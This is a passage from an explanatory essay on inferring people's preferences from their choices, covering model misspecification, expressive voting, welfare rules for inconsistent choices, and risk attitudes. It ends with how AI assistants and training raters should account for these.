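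In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an observer that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess about the reward. For example, a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more. In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better. Chan and colleagues used simulations because with real people they would have had no independent record of the true reward to compare with the inferred one.

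### Checking for a wrong model

An observer can test a model by checking its predictions at new probabilities. Suppose that in one model the commuter dislikes the motorway as much as 8 extra minutes of travel, and in another she doubles small chances of a jam. Both models explain her choices when the chance of a jam is 10%. When it falls to 5%, the motorway takes 24 minutes on average. Adding 8 minutes for her dislike makes this equivalent to 32, so the first model predicts that she takes the back road. Doubling the chance of a jam raises the average to only 28, so the second model predicts that she takes the motorway.

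Accurate predictions don't confirm the inferred reward, though a failed prediction is good evidence against the model. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the algorithm with the best predictions recovered almost none of the reward. The pair −*p* and −*R* also makes the same predictions as *p* and *R* in every situation. The observer therefore still has to assume something about what people want or how well they pursue it.

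Another check is to fit the reward separately at high and low stakes. Suppose a jam adds 40 minutes on some days and 80 on others. If the commuter dislikes the motorway, her dislike should be worth 8 minutes on both kinds of day. If she instead acts as if jams were twice as likely as they are, the dislike will seem to be worth 4 minutes when jams are short and 8 when they are long. Such a difference shows that the model is wrong but not how, because she might instead find very long trips especially unpleasant. People may also choose more carefully when more is at stake. That changes β and the overall scale of the fitted rewards, so the observer should compare the ratios between rewards, such as how many minutes the dislike is worth.

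The observer should also be suspicious if the fitted reward depends on something that shouldn't matter. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

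Freedman and colleagues simulated a similar mistake, in which a person showed a robot how to cross a grid containing lava. She considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot inferred her reward as if she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether. The inferred reward led the robot to act much worse than it would have with the correct set of routes. If she had taken a route that the robot's model ruled out, that would have shown the model was wrong, and they recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default behaviour.

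A strange-looking feature may still matter to the person, as the act of voting matters to the resident. To find out whether it does, the observer can change the feature or draw attention to the alternatives. If the shopper switches to the cheaper packet once someone points it out, she probably never cared about the packaging.

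## Using inferred preferences to decide on someone's behalf

Suppose the observer has avoided these errors and knows what moves the resident. She would pay €500 for the tax to fail, and having voted for it is worth €1 to her. The town now replaces the referendum with a decision by one resident, drawn at random. She is chosen, and a computer assistant has to decide on her behalf. Its data show that she voted for the tax (A) in large elections, and its fitted model correctly predicts that she would choose no tax (B) if she decided alone. The model measures how strongly each motive moves her, but it doesn't determine which motives the assistant should serve.

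### The result or the vote

The assistant could consider only her ranking of outcomes and choose B. Or it could also count the value she places on standing up for the homeless. The table shows how much better B is than A for her on each view, assuming she feels the same about a choice made in her name as about one she makes herself. The second row is for an ordinary referendum, where her vote has a one in a thousand chance of deciding the result.

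| The assistant's task | Counting only the outcome | Counting the vote as well |
|---|---|---|
| Decide the result | €500 | €499 |
| Fill in her ballot | €0.50 | −€0.50 |

If the assistant decides the result, it should choose B on either view, since the views differ only about the ballot. Respecting her expressive motive therefore doesn't require giving her the result she voted for.

She may feel differently about the assistant's vote than about her own, depending on its role. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes representatives, such as attorneys, from tools that people use to get a result. A representative should act as the client would. If the resident sees her assistant as a representative, she may be upset to learn that it voted against the shelter in her name. If she sees it as a tool, its vote doesn't reflect on her, and it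 should vote for B.

The assistant has a harder choice if it can draw lots. In the example of Borah's model, the person preferred B to A, but her favourite option was a lottery with a 7% chance of A. She liked the lottery because offering a chance felt decent, so it may do nothing for her if a machine sets it up. She might also lose interest if she noticed that she had treated 7% as if it were 32%. The person in Saito's model wanted a fair coin toss for the stranger's sake. The stranger gets the same chance whoever tosses the coin, so the assistant has a better reason to toss it.

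Thoma's *Merely Means Paternalist?* (2023) gives a general reason not to look only at outcomes: people can care about features of a lottery for their own sake. She adds that choices may not reveal this, since two people can choose identically even if one cares only about money and the other also cares about, say, the probability of avoiding a loss.

A third view is that the resident's vote reflects her better judgement. When she votes, almost none of her own money is at stake, so she can consider what would be right, whereas €500 may tempt her away from it when she decides alone. The euro figures don't rule out this view, because they measure the strength of each motive, not which one she would endorse. If she wishes she were more generous, the assistant might serve her better by choosing A.

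Economists who want to help people without imposing values on them often accept *means paternalism*, which overrides a person's choice of means but leaves her goals alone. The resident's conflict seems to be between goals. Thoma argues that resolving such a conflict without deferring to the person imposes goals on her. So the assistant should ask the resident if it can reach them.

But if her answer won't affect anything, saying "A" costs her nothing, just as in a large election. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones. The assistant should therefore tell her that it will carry out her answer, that the tax will cost her €500, and that her earlier choices conflict. If she still says "A", the assistant should act on her answer and conclude that its model was wrong or that she has changed her mind.

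### Rules for conflicting choices

When the assistant can't ask the person, it needs a rule for conflicting evidence. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious one in 2009. An observer may say that X is better than Y for a person only if she never chooses Y when X is available. The observer may first discard choices that other evidence shows to be unreliable, for example because she misunderstood the options.

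The resident's ballot was a choice between two lotteries. She chooses between A for certain and B for certain only when she decides alone, and then she chooses B. If the assistant describes the options correctly, this rule therefore favours B. If it treats her ballot as a choice of A over B, the rule gives no answer, because she has then chosen each over the other.

The rule doesn't assume that she has a hidden, consistent preference that her behaviour imperfectly expresses. Robert Sugden has criticised most work on the welfare of inconsistent people for assuming such a preference. Thoma (2021) argues in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* that Bernheim and Rangel's approach survives his criticism. But their approach often gives no answer, so it is little help to an assistant that must choose.

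*Choice and individual welfare* (Chambers and Hayashi, 2008) studies rules that always produce a ranking. It asks which gift to buy for a friend who chooses *x* when offered *x* or *y*, but *y* when offered *x*, *y* or *z*. The main axiom is that if a rule ranks *x* above *y* on each of two sets of choices, it must also do so on the combined data. Together with some further axioms, this implies that the rule scores each option by a weighted sum of how often the person chooses it in each situation.

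Suppose the resident votes for taxes like this one 80% of the time in large elections but chooses them only 10% of the time when deciding alone. With equal weights, A scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and B scores 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. If ballots count double, A scores higher, 1.7 to 1.3. The axioms don't determine which weights are right. To prioritize outcomes, an assistant could weight each situation by the chance that her choice takes effect, and B would then score much higher. The rule uses frequencies, not totals, so a thousand ballots don't outweigh a few decisions she made alone just because there are more of them.

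### Correcting a person's attitude to risk

The assistant faces a similar problem when its model includes probability weighting. The person in the earlier example has utility equal to money, but her weighting leads her to prefer €70 for sure over an 80% chance of €100, and a 20% chance of €100 over a 25% chance of €70.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, treat such weighting as a bias. They use prospect theory to estimate a person's utilities with the effect of the weighting removed, then find the option with the highest expected utility. They recommend this when an adviser can't work through the biases with the person. In her case, that option is the one with the higher average payout, so the assistant takes the chance of €100 both times and overrules her choice of the sure €70.

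As Thoma notes, they accept some departures from expected utility, since losses may matter more to someone than gains for good reasons. They correct only the part that depends on how the person frames the decision. In practice, an adviser may struggle to separate the effects of framing from what the person has good reason to care about.

Thoma's main objection is that the correction makes people risk-neutral about what they value, which even expected utility theory doesn't require. She imagines a Cookie Monster who values every cookie equally but prefers 47 cookies for sure to a coin toss between 100 and none. This preference isn't irrational, and expected utility theory can represent it with a concave utility function. The function then reflects his caution as well as how much he values cookies. Some studies find that utilities corrected with prospect theory match people's direct judgements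 of how much they value outcomes, but Thoma points out that these studies cover few kinds of gamble. Even if the corrected utilities are right, someone may want to be cautious in pursuing what she values.

If an adviser insists on expected utility, Thoma recommends the version that best fits the person's actual choices. An assistant using this version still has to overrule one of the two choices made by the person above. By her own valuations, she loses 10 if she has to gamble instead of taking the sure €70, but only 4 if she has to take the 25% chance of €70 instead of the 20% chance of €100. On that measure, the assistant should leave her the sure €70 and change the other choice.

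Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, would leave both choices as they are. On her account, the weights can express how much a person cares about what happens in the worse scenarios compared with the better ones, so they needn't be misjudged probabilities. Knowing how much the person values each outcome and how likely it is doesn't settle how to combine the two, and averaging is only one way.

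In Buchak's example, someone with a dull job worth 4 considers joining a start-up. The start-up will be worth at least 1 to him, with an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2 and a 1% chance of a further 1. He weights each chance by its square, so the start-up is worth

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.1001.

He keeps his job, although the start-up's average is 4.01. Buchak still requires monotonicity, and she thinks some coherent attitudes to risk are unreasonable, such as never leaving home for fear of an accident.

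Critics of theories like Buchak's object that such people can't rely on themselves to follow their plans. Suppose the person with the €70 and €100 prizes has only a one in four chance of getting to choose between the sure €70 and the gamble. Beforehand, she prefers the gamble because of her overall chances, as in Holt's example, and she tells her assistant to take it. Once she gets to choose, she wants the sure €70. The assistant has to disobey either her plan or her later wish. A defender can answer that she should stick to her plan, and an assistant could help her do so. But the assistant would then have to refuse a request that, on Buchak's view, would have been rational if she had been offered the choice outright.

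### Taking risks for another person

Even if someone's caution is rational, others may not have to share it when they act for her. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma compares three views: that a person choosing for someone else may use any rational attitude to risk, that they must use one particular attitude, and that they must defer to the other person's attitude.

Her example is a choice between a treatment that is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years and one with a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. Suppose the patient would choose the certain loss, but the patient's doctor chooses the gamble and she loses no years. If she was cautious only as a strategy for living longer, she has lost nothing she values. If she dislikes being exposed to the danger, the doctor has harmed her even though the gamble paid off. The case for deferring to people's caution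 is much stronger when they value safety for its own sake. An assistant could ask the patient whether she would mind if it had gambled for her and won. It should also ask how cautious she wants it to be, since some cautious people may want an agent that is bolder than they are.

Buchak recommends deferring to a person's attitude to risk when we know it, and otherwise assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude. Suppose an acquaintance hurts his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle much worse, while ice would help a pulled muscle a little and do nothing for a spasm. He might reasonably choose heat for himself, but Buchak thinks we should give him ice, because we would have more to answer for if he ended up in intense pain. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites Hecht's counterargument that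 a gamble can be permissible if it offers someone a chance of a minimally decent life that they would otherwise lack.

Caution doesn't help the resident's assistant choose between A and B, because both have certain outcomes. Buchak compares such cases to buying ice cream for someone who may like chocolate or vanilla. Neither flavour is the more cautious choice, but it helps to know what most people like.

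Deference becomes even harder when a choice affects several people. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, imagines two people with a moderate illness. One medicine would cure one of them completely and leave the other ill, with equal chances for each. Another would guarantee both a partial recovery. If both people like taking risks, they prefer the first medicine. That medicine is certain to leave one person cured and one ill, so anyone who defers to them has to say that this is a better result than two partial recoveries. If both are cautious, they prefer the second medicine, and deferring to them implies the opposite. So someone who judges results only by how well off people are must sometimes overrule a preference that everyone shares.

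Cibinel proves that the alternatives also have drawbacks. A theory that always respects such shared preferences either fails to take proper account of welfare or, even where there is no risk, gives some people's welfare priority because of their attitudes to risk. An assistant that serves a household or a town can't avoid this problem by learning each person's preferences more accurately.

### Matching AI systems to their users

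Clatterbuck and colleagues apply these questions to AI agents. Two people may agree that a new restaurant is more than twice as good as the old one and that they have a 50% chance of getting a table there, but still want different bookings because one of them would hate to miss dinner. An assistant that represents its user should usually defer to that user's attitude to risk, but Clatterbuck and colleagues think a self-driving car shouldn't copy an owner who likes to cut across lanes. It can also be unclear what deferring requires. A saver who avoids every short-term risk may make a poor retirement more likely, and she wants to avoid that risk too.

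Developers can already give language models different attitudes to risk. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents played a game in which places with more food had more predators. Agents told to act as particular kinds of people became clearly cautious, neutral or risk-seeking. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) reports that data pairing descriptions of people with their attitudes to risk helped models match individuals better, especially on complex tasks.

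A description can still mislead a model about the person it serves. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) warns that models may follow such descriptions inconsistently, particularly when the preferences are uncommon, and may fall back on stereotypes. A model told only that the resident votes for homeless shelters might well infer that she wants to pay for one.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), 296 people chose between lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI agent. One agent predicted each person's further choices from the instructions, and another predicted them from the person's past choices. The experimenters didn't tell people that these further choices would serve as the benchmark, so nobody had a reason to match an agent's predictions. The experiment tests how well an agent predicts someone's choices, but even perfect predictions wouldn't show that an agent deciding for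 someone should repeat that person's mistakes.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) makes a more basic criticism. It rejects the idea that AI systems should simply satisfy people's preferences, partly because a utility function leaves out much of what people mean by their values. It argues that systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected could agree on. Under such standards, a personal assistant may serve the resident's interest in keeping €500, but a system that sets the town's taxes also has to consider people who sleep on the street.

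### Collecting better data

A developer could avoid some of these problems by collecting data that distinguish people's motives for choosing. Suppose it offers writers two versions of an assistant, one that criticises their drafts frankly and one that encourages them. Some writers may ask for frankness because they think a serious writer would, even though they would prefer encouragement.

To find out, the developer can vary the chance that a writer's choice counts. Each writer picks a version and is told the chance, either 1% or 100%, that they will get it for a month. Otherwise they get a version at random. Each writer should see only one probability, as in the Zurich experiment. If more writers choose frankness at 1% than at 100%, some of them probably value asking for it more than having it. The developer needs about 290 writers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference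 as large as the one in Shayo and Harel's voting experiment (29% against 40%).

The writers should also know what they are choosing. A writer who hasn't seen the frank version may avoid it only because it might be cruel. The developer can show them samples first, then ask separately about a gamble, such as whether they would prefer the encouraging version for sure or a coin toss between the frank version and a plain one. Asking how much better one version is than another, with no chance involved, helps separate how much writers value each version from how much they dislike the gamble.

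The developer needs to ask about beliefs separately. A writer who thinks the developer will ignore her choice behaves as if it had little chance of counting, regardless of the instructions. The developer can ask her how likely she thinks her choice is to count and what she expects from each version. *Should I State or Should I Show?* paid people 25 cents for each correct guess about how accurately the agents would predict them, and a developer could reward guesses about its own procedure in the same way.

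She may come to regret even the choice that is certain to count. She might choose encouragement today and wish a month later that she had chosen criticism. After the month, the developer can show her the earlier choice and let her choose again, now knowing what both versions are like.

### Whether training ratings resemble votes

Raters who compare answers for a developer may be in a similar position to voters. Suppose a rater will use the finished model herself, and an encouraging model is worth €500 more to her than a frank one. If each of 100,000 comparisons moves the model one hundred-thousandth of the way from one style to the other, marking the encouraging answer as better is worth half a cent to her. She will mark the frank answer as better if choosing as a serious critic would gives her more than half a cent's worth of satisfaction.

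This is an inference from experiments on votes and gifts, not a finding about raters, whose situation is different. A vote usually changes nothing, whereas a rater's comparison may always change the model slightly. A rater may worry about a supervisor who checks her work. She may also be following instructions to judge quality, in which case her answer isn't meant to report what she wants. And if she will never use the model, she has no personal interest in the outcome that a low-stakes rating could hide. She is then more like the observers in Shayo and Harel's experiment, whose support for the equal division didn't depend on their chance of deciding.

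A developer could test whether raters choose differently when the choice affects them by telling some that they will definitely use the version they favour, and others that there is a 1% chance they will. If the groups chose differently, the developer would still have to decide which answers to train on. The choices of raters who will use the model themselves are the natural guide for a personal assistant. But if millions of other people will use the model, a rater with nothing at stake may give the better answer, for the same reason that we don't let judges rule on their own cases.
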